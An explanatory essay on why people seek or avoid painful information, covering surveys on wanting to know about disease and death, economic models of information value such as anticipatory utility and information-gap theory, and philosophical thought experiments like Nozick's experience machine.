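# Preferring painful truths to comforting illusions, and avoiding information

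## Choosing between a painful truth and a comforting illusion

Some truths hurt the people they concern, such as that they have an incurable disease or that their spouse is having an affair. Psychologists and economists study what people do when they could either learn such a truth or carry on without it. People who carry on without it sometimes hold a comforting illusion, a false belief that makes them feel better than the truth would. Philosophers are interested in the same choices because they seem to show whether people care about anything besides how their lives feel from the inside.

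People seem to give conflicting answers about whether they want painful information. In an Alzheimer's Association survey (2025) of more than 1,700 Americans aged 45 and over, 79% said they would want to know if they had Alzheimer's disease before symptoms appeared or interfered with daily life. But when Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), asked a representative sample of German adults whether they would want to know today when they will die, 87.7% said no. Whether these answers really conflict depends on how much people would have valued the information, and in what way.

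### What counts as choosing not to know

Information avoidance is any behaviour that prevents or delays learning available information that may be unwelcome, such as leaving a letter unopened or putting off a blood test for a year. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) also include reading a bad report and then avoiding the obvious conclusion. They require that the person knows the information is available and would avoid it even if it were free. A psychology review, also titled *Information Avoidance*, notes that several definitions are in use and that avoiding information differs from merely not looking for it.

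Deliberate ignorance is narrower. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero define it as choosing not to know the answer to a question one cares about, even when the answer is free or nearly free. The answer can concern the past, the present or the future, and it can be certain or only probable. A man who wonders whether he is his child's biological father is choosing deliberate ignorance if he turns down a free test or stops a relative from telling him.

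Much ordinary ignorance fails one condition or the other. Most people cannot name the winning bids at the last classic car auction because they do not care. A shopper who stops comparing used cars after the fifth dealer does care, but the money they would probably save isn't worth another afternoon of looking. And a patient whose doctor conceals a cancer diagnosis did not choose to be ignorant, nor did smokers when tobacco companies obscured the evidence on cancer.

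In practice, cost is the biggest obstacle to identifying information avoidance. When a patient declines an expensive medical test, an observer can't tell whether the reason was money or dread. Golman and colleagues note that the patient may also use the price as an excuse, to other people or to themselves. Refusing a free test is clearer evidence of avoidance, and paying to stay ignorant is clearer still.

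Dread is also not the only reason to refuse a free answer. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero distinguish four motives for deliberate ignorance:

- Avoiding bad feelings, particularly when nobody can prevent the bad event. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced on condition that nobody tell him his result for ApoE4, a gene that indicates the risk of Alzheimer's.
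- Keeping suspense and surprise, as when expectant parents ask not to hear the sex of their baby.
- Gaining a strategic advantage. A pedestrian who stares at a phone leaves everyone else the job of stepping aside, and a banker who never looks into a risk can deflect criticism later.
- Being fair. American courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury for this reason.

The wish to avoid bad feelings is the only motive for avoiding information that involves a choice between comfort and truth, so it is the focus from here on. The other motives matter mostly as confounders. For example, a banker who ignores a risk report may have a different motive and not find the report painful.

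### Three reasons to want information

On the standard economic view, as Golman and colleagues describe it, information is valuable only insofar as it improves decisions. On this view, a useless fact is worth nothing but does no harm, since one can ignore it, so nobody should actively avoid a fact unless ignorance brings a strategic advantage. But people pay to learn things that are apparently of no use to them, and they turn down free information that could help them.

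In *Would You Want to Know?* (2020), the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein give three reasons for wanting information, where the standard view has only one. They illustrate these reasons with a story from Sunstein's family. In 1976 Sunstein's father, a strong, athletic man of sixty, began to stumble on the tennis court. After hospital tests, Sunstein's mother told her husband that he just had normal headaches and was going to be fine, and the three of them celebrated with a meal in the hospital. An hour later, in the car, she told her son that his father had a fatal brain tumour and probably eighteen months to live, and that they were not going to tell him.

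Information has instrumental value when it leads to better decisions. The doctors could do nothing about the tumour, so Sunstein's mother probably judged that the diagnosis would not help her husband act differently. Hedonic value depends on how it feels to know something, and here it was plainly negative. Cognitive value is the value of understanding something better, apart from any use or feeling. Sunstein's father would have understood his own condition, but his wife may have thought that this was not worth much to him, and after weighing all three values she did not tell him.

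That is Sharot and Sunstein's reconstruction (they say "probably", and allow that the reckoning was unconscious), and it seems to underestimate the instrumental value of knowing. A man with eighteen months left can settle his affairs and decide whom to see, whether or not doctors can treat him. Australians surveyed about dementia in *What is a 'timely' diagnosis?* most often explained their wish for an early diagnosis by saying that they wanted to "make the most of life". That is as much a use of information as choosing a treatment. The story is also not a case of deliberate ignorance, since Sunstein's father never had the choice and his comforting illusion came from his wife.

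Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, put numbers on the three reasons. In their first experiment, participants imagined that family and friends had rated them on 40 traits, such as "intelligent" or "unreliable", and said how much they wanted to see each rating. For each trait they then answered further questions:

- How useful would it be to know the rating? The answer stood for instrumental value.
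- How would you feel if you knew it, and how would you feel if you never knew? The difference between the two answers stood for hedonic value.
- How often do you think about this trait? The answer stood for cognitive value.

Each of the three measures helped to predict what people wanted to see, and each can be positive, negative or zero.

The hedonic measure compares knowing with not knowing, so bad news can have positive hedonic value for a person who would be even more miserable not knowing. The cognitive measure is less reliable, because people may think often about their intelligence out of vanity or worry rather than a desire to understand themselves for its own sake. Kelly and Sharot acknowledge that they could have used other questions to measure the three values. Their result therefore does not settle whether people value knowledge for itself.

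### The painful-and-useless test

A different approach is to look for a choice that use and feeling cannot explain. Suppose, simplifying Kelly and Sharot's model a little, that the total value of a piece of information to a person is

V = aI + bH + cC

where I, H and C are its instrumental, hedonic and cognitive value, and a, b and c are the (positive) weights that the person gives to each. The person seeks the information if V is above zero and avoids it if V is below zero.

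An observer sees only the choice, which gives away the sign of V and nothing else. If the information was useful, then aI may account for the choice to learn it without any help from C. If it was pleasant, bH may do the same. But suppose that I is zero and H is negative, and the person chooses to learn anyway. Then cC must be positive, and large enough to outweigh the pain. So only a choice to learn something both painful and useless suggests that a person values knowledge for itself. ("Suggests", because a person might have some motive that the equation leaves out, such as wanting to look brave.)

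| | Pleasant to know | Painful to know |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful** | *Example: a good exam result that a student needs for an application.* Use or pleasure could explain a choice to learn, so the choice reveals little. | *Example: early diagnosis of a treatable disease.* A choice to learn may mean only that use outweighed pain. A refusal shows that pain outweighed use. |
| **Useless** | *Example: a second look at savings that one already knows have grown.* Pleasure alone could explain a choice to learn. | *Example: proof that a partner, now dead, was unfaithful years ago.* A choice to learn suggests that the person values knowledge for itself. A refusal shows only that the pain was greater than whatever value the knowledge had. |

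In the bottom right cell, choosing to learn is evidence that C matters to the person, but refusing is not evidence that C is zero, because the person may value the truth quite a lot and dread it more. Even if nine out of ten people in a survey refused, the result would not show how much those nine cared about knowing.

The two opening findings belong in the top right cell instead, because both concern useful information. An early diagnosis of Alzheimer's is useful, and Alzheimer's Association respondents gave access to early treatment and care as their main reason for wanting a simple test. The date of one's death is less obviously useful, but Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero point out that somebody who learns of an early death can plan the remaining time better, and that one can make a rational case for wanting to know. The answers to the two questions are compatible, since it may be that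 most people will accept painful news if it comes with a treatment and refuse it if all they can do is plan around it. If so, we learn something about how people weigh usefulness against dread, but almost nothing about whether anyone values the truth for itself.

Clear cases of people choosing a painful truth for its own sake are hard to find, partly because it is difficult to establish that information is useless. When Sharot was pregnant with her second child, her doctor offered a test for genetic abnormalities linked to a large range of diseases. She accepted immediately, with no idea what she would do with the results. Sharot and Sunstein observe that this choice fits classic economic theory, since information with no use today may be useful later, so it doesn't clearly show a desire to know for the sake of knowing. The test could also have brought good news, and it did. Sunstein's mother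 knew the diagnosis when she decided what to do with it, but people deciding for themselves whether to learn something rarely know what they will find out, and some hope for relief. The best cases are therefore those in which the person already expects the answer to hurt.

Golman and Loewenstein (2014), in *Curiosity, Information Gaps, and the Utility of Knowledge*, treat curiosity as a desire for knowledge for its own sake, separate from material benefit and from whether the subject is pleasant to think about. On that account, a person who learns a painful and useless fact out of curiosity passes the test. A sceptic will answer that curiosity is itself uncomfortable. *The demand for and avoidance of information* describes it as a desire to fill "information gaps", meaning specific unanswered questions that capture attention, and being unable to stop thinking about a question can be unpleasant.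 If the answer relieves that discomfort, the choice was hedonic after all. The only way to deal with this objection is to measure how bad *not* knowing feels, as Kelly and Sharot did, and to count a fact as painful only if knowing it feels worse.

### Why philosophers care about these choices

Felt wellbeing is how good or bad a person's experiences are to them. Wellbeing is a broader idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry explains as whatever is ultimately good *for* a person, as opposed to morally good or good for someone else. Hedonism about wellbeing is the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life better or worse for the person living it. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on its duration and intensity. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets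 no enjoyment from it. It also implies that Sunstein's mother benefited her husband, provided that the illusion held and did not deprive him of better experiences later. On this view, the truth could have been good for him only through its effects on how he felt.

If people knowingly choose painful and useless truths, they seem to want something for themselves besides good experiences. This bears most directly on a different doctrine, psychological hedonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* entry defines as the thesis that only pleasure and pain move us. That is an empirical claim about everybody, and according to an earlier version of the entry, a single confirmed case of a person moved by anything else would refute it. One clean choice in the bottom right cell would therefore be enough to refute psychological hedonism.

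Hedonism about wellbeing is harder to refute with such choices, because it concerns what is good for people, and people can want things that do them no good. They can also want the truth for moral reasons, such as a duty to their families. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) discusses the experience machine, a thought experiment about a pleasurable simulated life, and sets moral reasons aside by asking readers to imagine that they are the last person alive. Most people still recoil from the machine, mainly because they want to do things in the real world. The institute takes this to lead to desire theories, on which a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. A hedonist can grant that people have such desires but deny that fulfilling them benefits a person who feels no difference. Drawing a conclusion about wellbeing from people's choices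 therefore requires the further premise that what people want for themselves is a guide to what is good for them. Refusing to learn a painful truth does not establish hedonism either, since a person can think a truth well worth having and still be too frightened to ask for it.

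## Theories of why people seek or avoid bad news

A mathematical proof supports the standard economic view that a useless fact is worth nothing but does no harm. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known version in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners: Frank Ramsey, who made the argument in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson, whose 1931 paper later writers neglected.

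Suppose a patient has a 0.5 chance of having a disease, and a harsh treatment would be worth +60 to them if they are ill and −60 if they are healthy. Without a test, the treatment is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 60 = 0 on average, the same as doing nothing. A free and perfect test would let them take the treatment only if they are ill, which is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30 on average. The instrumental value of the test is therefore 30.

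Good's proof shows that this value can never fall below zero. Write P(e) for the probability of a test result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of an action a once the person has seen that result. Then

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

where each sum runs over the possible results and each maximum over the possible actions. On the left, the person looks first and then picks the best action for whatever they saw. On the right, they pick one action in advance and stick to it. The left side can't be smaller, because somebody who has looked can still do exactly what they would have done without looking. The two sides are equal when no result would change the decision, and then looking is pointless but harmless. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, generalises the argument to evidence that is itself uncertain, such as something glimpsed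 in poor light.

### The assumption that fails

The proof assumes that the person maximises expected utility and revises their beliefs by the rules of probability. It also assumes that looking takes no money, time or effort and does not change the facts that determine how well each action turns out. The last assumption is that the person's utility depends only on what they do and how the world is. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, describe such a person as "emotionally neutral" towards their own beliefs. The patient in the example cares about being ill and about taking the treatment, but spending months *believing* that they are ill does not itself affect their utility.

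That last assumption fails when beliefs themselves feel good or bad. One could also say that the test isn't really free, since it can cause dread. But unlike an ordinary fee, dread comes only if the news is bad, and good news brings relief. Whether the test is worth having then depends on how the dread and the relief balance out.

The theorem can also fail for reasons unrelated to comfort. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold for people whose beliefs are too vague to express as single probabilities, at least on the plausible theories of how such people decide. Lack of self-control is a more everyday reason. A student who suspects that a good mock exam result would make them stop revising might sensibly choose not to see it, though an observer could easily mistake this for dread. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero suggest that a smoker may avoid learning what will kill him partly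 because he expects he would fail to quit even if he knew.

### Two patients who fear the same disease

Let u(p) be how a person feels when they believe they have the disease with probability p. A person certain of being healthy has u(0) = 0, and one certain of being ill has u(1) = −100. Ruth and Tom each have a 0.5 chance of having the disease, and for now we assume there is no treatment, so the test has no use.

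Ruth's feelings follow u(p) = −100p², where p is the probability she assigns to bad news. If she stays ignorant, p remains 0.5 and she feels −100 × 0.25 = −25. If she takes the test, she has an even chance of −100 or 0, which averages −50, so she avoids the test.

Tom's feelings follow u(p) = −100√p. His utility is about −71 if he remains ignorant and averages −50 if he takes the test, the same average as Ruth's, so he takes it.

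Ruth and Tom agree about how likely the disease is and how terrible it would be to have it. They differ only in how uncertainty feels to them. Ruth's worry stays fairly mild until illness is close to certain, so bad news would make her feel 75 points worse and good news only 25 points better. At even odds, Tom already feels most of the dread of a definite diagnosis, so bad news would make him feel 29 points worse and good news 71 points better.

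Now bring back the treatment, so that the test improves decisions by 30 on average.

| | Staying ignorant | Knowing, with no treatment | Knowing, with a treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ruth**, u(p) = −100p² | −25 | −50 | −20 |
| **Tom**, u(p) = −100√p | −71 | −50 | −20 |

Ruth now takes the test, since −20 is better than −25. If the treatment had made the test worth only 20 to her, she would still have refused it, although it was free and useful. Good's theorem rules out this kind of refusal.

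Whether someone avoids a test depends more on the shape of u than on how low it goes. Ruth's curve is concave (it bends downwards), and anyone with a concave curve will avoid useless tests. Tom's is convex, so he would want the test even if it were useless. A third person with u(p) = −100p would feel −50 on average with or without the test, and so would not care whether they took it. Bad news hurting is therefore not enough to explain avoidance. A person who revises their beliefs correctly cannot expect a test to make their outlook gloomier on average, because their beliefs already include the chance of bad news.

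Tom accepts a useless test that may bring terrible news because knowing feels better to him than not knowing. He is seeking relief, though an observer could easily think he values the truth for itself. Whether most people resemble Ruth or Tom is an empirical question, and studies of stress under uncertainty have some bearing on it.

### Anticipatory utility

In models of anticipatory utility, people have feelings about the future before it arrives. The standard reference, Caplin and Leahy's *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001), extends expected utility to people who feel hope or anxiety while they wait for uncertainty to resolve. In its two-period model, a person's utility in the first period depends partly on what they believe about the second.

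People's preferences may therefore be inconsistent over time. Someone might choose a safe investment partly to sleep well until it pays out. After it pays out, those nights no longer matter to them, and they may wish they had taken the risk.

In a later paper, which Eliaz and Spiegler summarise, Caplin and Leahy consider a doctor who knows whether a patient's health is good or bad and must decide whether to reveal it. Some patients want their beliefs to stay as close as possible to what they were at the start, and others want the opposite. The doctor wants to do what is best for the patient, which depends entirely on this preference, but can't tell the two types apart. The patient therefore declares a type first, and the doctor then decides whether to speak.

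Barigozzi and Levaggi (2008), in *Emotional Decision-Makers and Anomalous Attitudes towards Information*, use a simple version of the Caplin–Leahy model to study how accurate people want information to be, given the trade-off between dread and usefulness. More accurate information leads to better decisions but may also cause more distress.

The theory predicts that a person will decline useless information if knowing it would feel worse on average than not knowing. Someone like Ruth will decline at any odds, because her expected loss from a useless test is 100p(1 − p), where p is her chance of having the disease. The loss is 25 at even odds, 9 at a one-in-ten chance, and zero only when she is already certain.

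Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025), in *Heads in the Sand*, extend this kind of model to groups. If a bank's assets are junk, for example, its future depends on how many employees find out in time and change course. The more employees avoid finding out, the worse the outcome if the assets are junk, and the more it would hurt a colleague to learn that they are. Avoidance can therefore spread from one employee to another, although the model predicts the reverse for people with some other utility functions.

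They tested this in an experiment where the bad outcome was having to listen to distressing screams. Each participant could find out at the start whether the screams were coming, and the more group members chose to find out, the quieter the screams would be. Of the participants told that 80% of an earlier group had avoided the information, 33% avoided it too, compared with 24% of those told that only 20% had. The first group also expected to feel worse than the second if they learned bad news, but the two groups did not differ in how they expected to feel after good news. This is good evidence for the anticipatory mechanism, because conformity alone would not make people expect only bad news to feel worse.

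### What curvature cannot explain

Eliaz and Spiegler show that the model does not support the explanation most people would give for why Ruth avoids the test, which is that she is afraid of being ill.

Adding 200p to Ruth's curve shows why. The new curve, u(p) = 200p − 100p², describes a person who feels 0 when certain of being healthy and +100 when certain of being ill. At even odds they feel 75, and the test would bring them down to 50 on average. They lose 25 by taking it, just as Ruth does, and their loss matches hers at every other probability too. Somebody who longs to be ill and somebody who dreads it will therefore make the same choices about useless tests. Avoidance in this model comes from the bend in the curve, and which outcome the person would like to believe in has no effect.

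Eliaz and Spiegler also describe some attitudes to information that the model was supposed to explain but can't. In one example, a patient prefers more accurate tests when nearly sure of being healthy and less accurate ones when nearly sure of being ill. In another, a doctoral student chooses between three advisers. An honest one always tells the truth about the thesis, a lenient one sometimes praises bad work, and a tough one sometimes condemns good work. The student ranks the lenient adviser first and the tough one last. No function u(p) produces this ranking if the student updates correctly, even though the student seems simply to want good news.

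The result about the patient applies only to someone whose taste for accuracy covers imperfect tests as well as perfect ones. The model can more easily accommodate choices about a single test that settles the matter. Suppose, as before, that a person feels 0 when certain of being healthy and −100 when certain of being ill, but now feels −30 at a 20% chance of illness and −70 at an 80% chance. At 20%, the test gives −20 on average, so they take it. At 80%, it gives −80, so they refuse. The model can therefore handle people who stop wanting a definite answer as their prospects get worse, provided their feelings have roughly this S shape.

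Eliaz and Spiegler suggest three ways to repair the model: give up expected utility, let feelings depend on what the person believed beforehand, or, as they prefer, give up the assumption that people update their beliefs correctly.

### Chosen optimism

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) drop the assumption that people's beliefs are correct. In their theory, people hold the beliefs that make them best off overall, given that optimism is pleasant now but leads to worse decisions later.

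In a simple two-period version, overall wellbeing is

W = ½βÊ[u(c₂)] + ½βE[u(c₂)]

where c₂ is what the person will consume later and β discounts the future. Ê is the expectation according to the person's own beliefs, and E is the true expectation. The first term is the pleasure of looking forward, and it rises with optimism. The second is what actually happens, and it suffers when optimism leads to bad choices. The person acts sensibly given what they believe, but what they believe is tilted.

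Brunnermeier and Parker argue that a small optimistic bias can leave people better off, because it brings a first-order gain in anticipation and typically only a second-order loss in outcomes. Small errors hardly matter near the best decision, so an investor who holds slightly too many shares does almost as well as one who holds the right number. Suppose that each step of optimism adds 10 to the pleasure of anticipation, while n steps reduce the value of outcomes by n² through worse decisions. The net gain is 9 after one step, peaks at 25 after five, and falls to zero after ten. The theory therefore predicts moderate optimism where decisions matter. In Brunnermeier and Parker's portfolio example, investors overestimate their returns.

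When a fact is useless, a false belief about it cannot lead to a bad decision. If there were no treatment and Ruth and Tom could believe whatever suited them, both would do best to believe they were healthy, and would feel 0 until symptoms proved them wrong. Taking the test would leave them at −50 on average, so both would refuse it, including Tom, who took it when his beliefs had to match the odds. Of the theories here, this one explains comforting illusions most directly, and it predicts that they will be largest when the truth is useless.

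Anxiety is a difficulty for Brunnermeier and Parker's theory that people choose optimistic beliefs because those beliefs feel better. Many people lie awake before a biopsy result, and they would presumably stop if they could simply decide to feel confident. In the theory, a person chooses beliefs only once and then updates them in the normal way. Brunnermeier and Parker allow that this can be read as a choice of starting assumptions, which is more plausible than choosing a new belief every night. But it means that optimism can wear off as evidence comes in, and a doctor's decision to order a biopsy is already some evidence that something may be wrong.

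### Information gaps and attention

Neither anticipatory utility nor chosen optimism explains why anyone would want the answer to a riddle, since nobody has hopes or fears about what the answer will be. Golman and Loewenstein developed information-gap theory to explain both curiosity and avoidance, and *The demand for and avoidance of information* works out the details.

The central idea is that beliefs affect how people feel only to the extent that they pay attention to them. Three things determine how much attention an information gap, or unanswered question, gets:

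- Importance, which depends on how far the person's utility would differ between the possible answers, even if they can do nothing about it.
- Salience, which depends on context. A question about a performance review is more salient on the day of the review than a month later.
- Surprise, which comes with the answer and depends on how much the answer changes the person's beliefs. Learning something one gave a one-in-eight chance is three times as surprising, on the theory's measure, as learning how a coin landed. The extra attention fades once the person gets used to the news.

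In one theory, the desire for information is the sum of three parts. The first is instrumental value. The second is curiosity, the gain from becoming less uncertain while attention to the subject stays the same. The third is motivated attention, the gain or loss from thinking more about the subject after learning the answer.

To see how the parts interact in a simplified case, suppose we score a person's expectations about a question, subtract a penalty for uncertainty, and multiply the result by the attention they give the question to get its contribution to their utility. As before, the chance of illness is 0.5, illness scores −100 and health scores 0, so their expectations score −50. Suppose also that the penalty for uncertainty is 40 and that getting the test result raises attention by 0.3.

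If the person rarely thinks about the disease, their attention might be 0.2. Curiosity then adds 0.2 × 40 = 8 to the value of taking the test, and motivated attention subtracts 0.3 × 50 = 15, so they decline it. If the disease is on their mind for much of the day, attention might be 0.6. Curiosity then adds 0.6 × 40 = 24, motivated attention still subtracts 15, and they take the test. The odds, the stakes and the person's feelings about illness are the same in both cases.

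The theory therefore predicts that people will seek out painful and useless facts only when the question is already bothering them. A widow who has never doubted her late husband may give the executor a sealed bundle of letters without reading them. If a cousin made an odd remark at the funeral, she may open them that night, although they are no more useful to her than before and she may now be more afraid of what they say.

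The theory also avoids the problem Eliaz and Spiegler found, because avoidance no longer depends on curvature. If the possible answers were 0 and +100 instead of −100 and 0, the extra attention would be welcome, and motivated attention would add 15 instead of subtracting 15. So one person can consistently seek news they expect to be good and avoid news they expect to be bad, as many investors do by checking their portfolios in rising markets but not in falling ones.

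Information-gap theory also differs from models in which people simply like or dislike resolving uncertainty because it takes attention into account. Suppose two football matches go into extra time and a fan's team has the same chance in each, but the fan has watched one match from the start and only just switched on the other. Models based only on probabilities imply equal interest in both results, while information-gap theory implies more interest in the match that already has the fan's attention. Five online experiments by Golman, Loewenstein and two colleagues support the predicted effects of importance, salience and how good the expected news is.

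### Anticipated regret

In every theory described so far, people weigh up how they will feel on average. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero propose instead that people avoid the choice they might regret most. Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel after choosing one option and learning how the other would have turned out.

They apply this to the question "Would you want to know today when you will die?" The value of knowing is its benefits minus its emotional harm, and staying ignorant has a value of zero. For a 50-year-old, they suggest −50 for learning of a short life, 0 for an average one and +20 for a long one.

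| | Short life | Average life | Long life | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of knowing** | −50 | 0 | +20 | |
| **Regret after choosing to know** | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| **Regret after choosing ignorance** | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

If a 50-year-old asks how long they will live and learns that they will die young, they will wish they had not asked, and their regret is 50. If they don't ask and turn out to have a long life ahead, they have missed some reassurance, and their regret is 20. The minimax rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smaller, so the 50-year-old chooses not to find out.

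The minimax rule doesn't use probabilities. Suppose the 50-year-old thinks they have a 10% chance of a short life and a 60% chance of a long one. Knowing is then worth −5 + 12 = +7 on average, so somebody who went by averages would ask. Somebody who follows the minimax rule would still refuse, because the worst regret hasn't changed. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero see this as an advantage when people can't estimate the odds well, such as the odds that their own marriage will end in divorce. It also makes the rule extremely cautious, because one sufficiently horrible possible answer is enough to make a person refuse, however unlikely that answer is.

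The theory extends to pleasant events if knowing the outcome would spoil the surprise. A fan watching a recorded match may be curious about the score but expect to regret hearing it more than waiting for it.

Four predictions follow from the theory:

- People who prefer a sure gain to a gamble with a higher average payoff will more often choose ignorance.
- So will people who prefer a sure loss to a gamble with a smaller average loss.
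- So will people who buy optional insurance, which is a sure small loss accepted in place of a possible large one.
- People will be less willing to know as an event gets closer.

The predictions about gambles depend on whether people expect to learn the outcome of the option they reject. In the usual experiment, participants who take the sure thing never find out how the gamble would have turned out, so they have nothing to regret. The psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues varied which outcomes participants would learn. In their studies, 70% chose the safer gamble when they would learn only its outcome, but 60% chose the riskier gamble when they would learn only the outcome of that one. An ordinary dislike of risk would not produce this reversal.

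The prediction about time assumes that the values become more extreme as an event approaches. For a 20-year-old, the three values might be −10, 0 and +10. The largest regret is 10 either way, so the 20-year-old has no preference. The prediction is the opposite of the common idea that people take more interest in events as they come nearer.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's surveys found mostly small differences in the predicted directions, but they did not measure how much regret people expected or whether the largest regret decided their answers. This matters because the rule's predictions depend heavily on the values. For example, changing +20 to +60 makes the rule predict that the 50-year-old wants to know. Unless researchers measure the values separately from the choice, they can fit the rule to almost any answer afterwards.

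Feedback also makes the theory hard to apply to painful facts about the past. The theory applies where people will eventually find out what they chose not to know, as they more or less do with the date of their death. But a widow who burns the letters will probably never learn what was in them, so burning them, like the sure option in the gambles, can't lead to regret. By that logic she should burn them if there is any chance they contain something hurtful, whether or not she wonders what they say.

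### Room for knowledge apart from feeling

In the anticipatory-utility and optimism models, people learn facts only because the facts are useful or because knowing feels better than not knowing. These models therefore can't explain why someone would knowingly give up comfortable ignorance for a painful and useless truth.

Regret theory is harder to classify. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero let the value of knowing stand for life satisfaction, happiness or benefit, and they mention curiosity as one reason to want to know a match result. The +20 could therefore include a desire for knowledge. But the theory would not distinguish that desire from the pleasure of good news or the convenience of being able to plan, so we can't tell from a choice that fits the theory which of them motivated it.

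Only information-gap theory gives the desire to know its own term in the equation, and that term stays positive even when the answer is painful and useless. The theory does not rule out that curiosity is itself a discomfort, because the equation is the same whether the term represents that feeling or a preference that people act on without feeling any better. Sharot and Sunstein separate cognitive value from feeling more explicitly, but they offer no theory of when people will care about understanding enough to suffer for it.

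In information-gap theory, utility depends on what people believe and how much attention they pay to it. Even the curiosity term concerns how confident people are, and they can be confident and wrong. When Sunstein's father believed his wife's assurance that he just had normal headaches, his uncertainty went away as completely as if she had been right. A healthy man who was told the same thing would have had the same beliefs and attention, and therefore the same utility, at least until the father's tumour got worse. To describe somebody who would mind the difference, the theory would need a term that depends on whether the belief is *true*.

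## Thought experiments about living in an illusion

Philosophers have used imaginary cases to test whether people care if a belief is true when a false one would feel exactly the same. The best known is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you feel as if you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick's 1989 version, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, adds that you would stay connected for life and not remember plugging in. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, and everyone else can use one too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick expected most people to refuse.

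Shelly Kagan developed the case of the deceived businessman, which involves no technology, from an idea of Thomas Nagel's. In the version told by Weijers and Nicholls (2018), two businessmen die believing that they had a loving wife, adoring children, a successful business and the respect of their community. One was right, but the other's wife was cheating on him, his children and neighbours were using him, and his business partner had been stealing from the business, which would soon be bankrupt. The two men felt the same throughout their lives, so hedonism about wellbeing implies that their lives were equally good for them. Most people who hear the case think the man who wasn't deceived had the better life.

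### From refusing the machine to rejecting hedonism

Weijers and Nicholls set out what may be the best version of the argument against hedonism about wellbeing. Slightly shortened, it goes like this:

1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality anyway, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
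4. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality is good for a person in itself.
5. If hedonism about wellbeing is true, only pleasure and pain are good or bad for a person in themselves.
6. So it is rational to believe that hedonism about wellbeing is false.

A survey can check step 2. Steps 3 and 4 each fail if something else explains the facts better. Step 3 would be enough to refute psychological hedonism, but the case against hedonism about wellbeing also needs step 4. Step 4 has to be an inference to the best explanation, because it is invalid as a strict deduction. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that someone who doesn't is mistaken.

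Refusing the machine also seems to pass the painful-and-useless test, since the person gives up a great deal of pleasure for nothing useful in return. But it passes only if people accept the case as Nozick described it.

### How people answer

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's 1974 version to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, used a shorter version, and 71% refused the machine. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gave 140 American online workers a version that left less room for misunderstanding, and 58% refused. Most participants chose reality in all three studies, but 58% is hardly the "vast majority" of step 2.

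Many people who refuse seem not to accept the terms of the case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34% of the students who turned down Nozick's machine rejected one of its stipulations, for example by worrying that it would malfunction. Some said they had responsibilities to others. Weijers also counted 10% as having an overactive imagination, including people who called the machine "scary or unnatural". That seems unfair, since Nozick himself gave the machine's artificiality as one reason for staying out. In 2018, Guido Löhr found imaginative failures of these kinds in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople.

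If people refuse mainly because they distrust the machine, a more familiar technology should make the offer more attractive. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. But the pill also differs from the machine in that it makes people feel wonderful without putting them in an illusion. The extra acceptances could come from people who dislike electrodes, or from people who want more pleasure but do not want to live in an illusion, and the second group would be evidence for Nozick's view.

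### Status quo bias

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer the present state of affairs because it is the present one. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites two studies that give some evidence of it in everyday choices. In one, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, then offered to swap. About half the students should have received the item they liked less, but only about 10% swapped. In the other, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers had an expensive, reliable service and others had a cheap, less reliable one. In each group, around 60% preferred the combination labelled as their own, and only 6% wanted what the other group had.

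Since readers of Nozick's case start out in reality, the same bias might explain why they want to stay there. One can test this by reversing the case. Felipe De Brigard told students in a 2010 study that they had been living in an experience machine all along, and asked whether they wanted to leave. He varied what they would find outside, with 24 students for each version:

- When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% stayed in the machine.
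- When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% stayed.
- When he did not describe it, reality was about as attractive as it was with Monaco.

In a further version, students read that life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far", and 59% stayed.

The prison result is weak evidence about status quo bias, because anyone who cares about pleasure has an obvious reason to avoid prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed case, but doesn't mention that reality meant prison. The Monaco case is a better test. If people valued both pleasure and reality and had no attachment to the life they knew, nearly all of them should have left, but half stayed. However, with only 24 students, the margin of error is about 20 points either way. De Brigard also didn't give Nozick's original case to a comparable group,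 so nobody knows how those students would have answered it.

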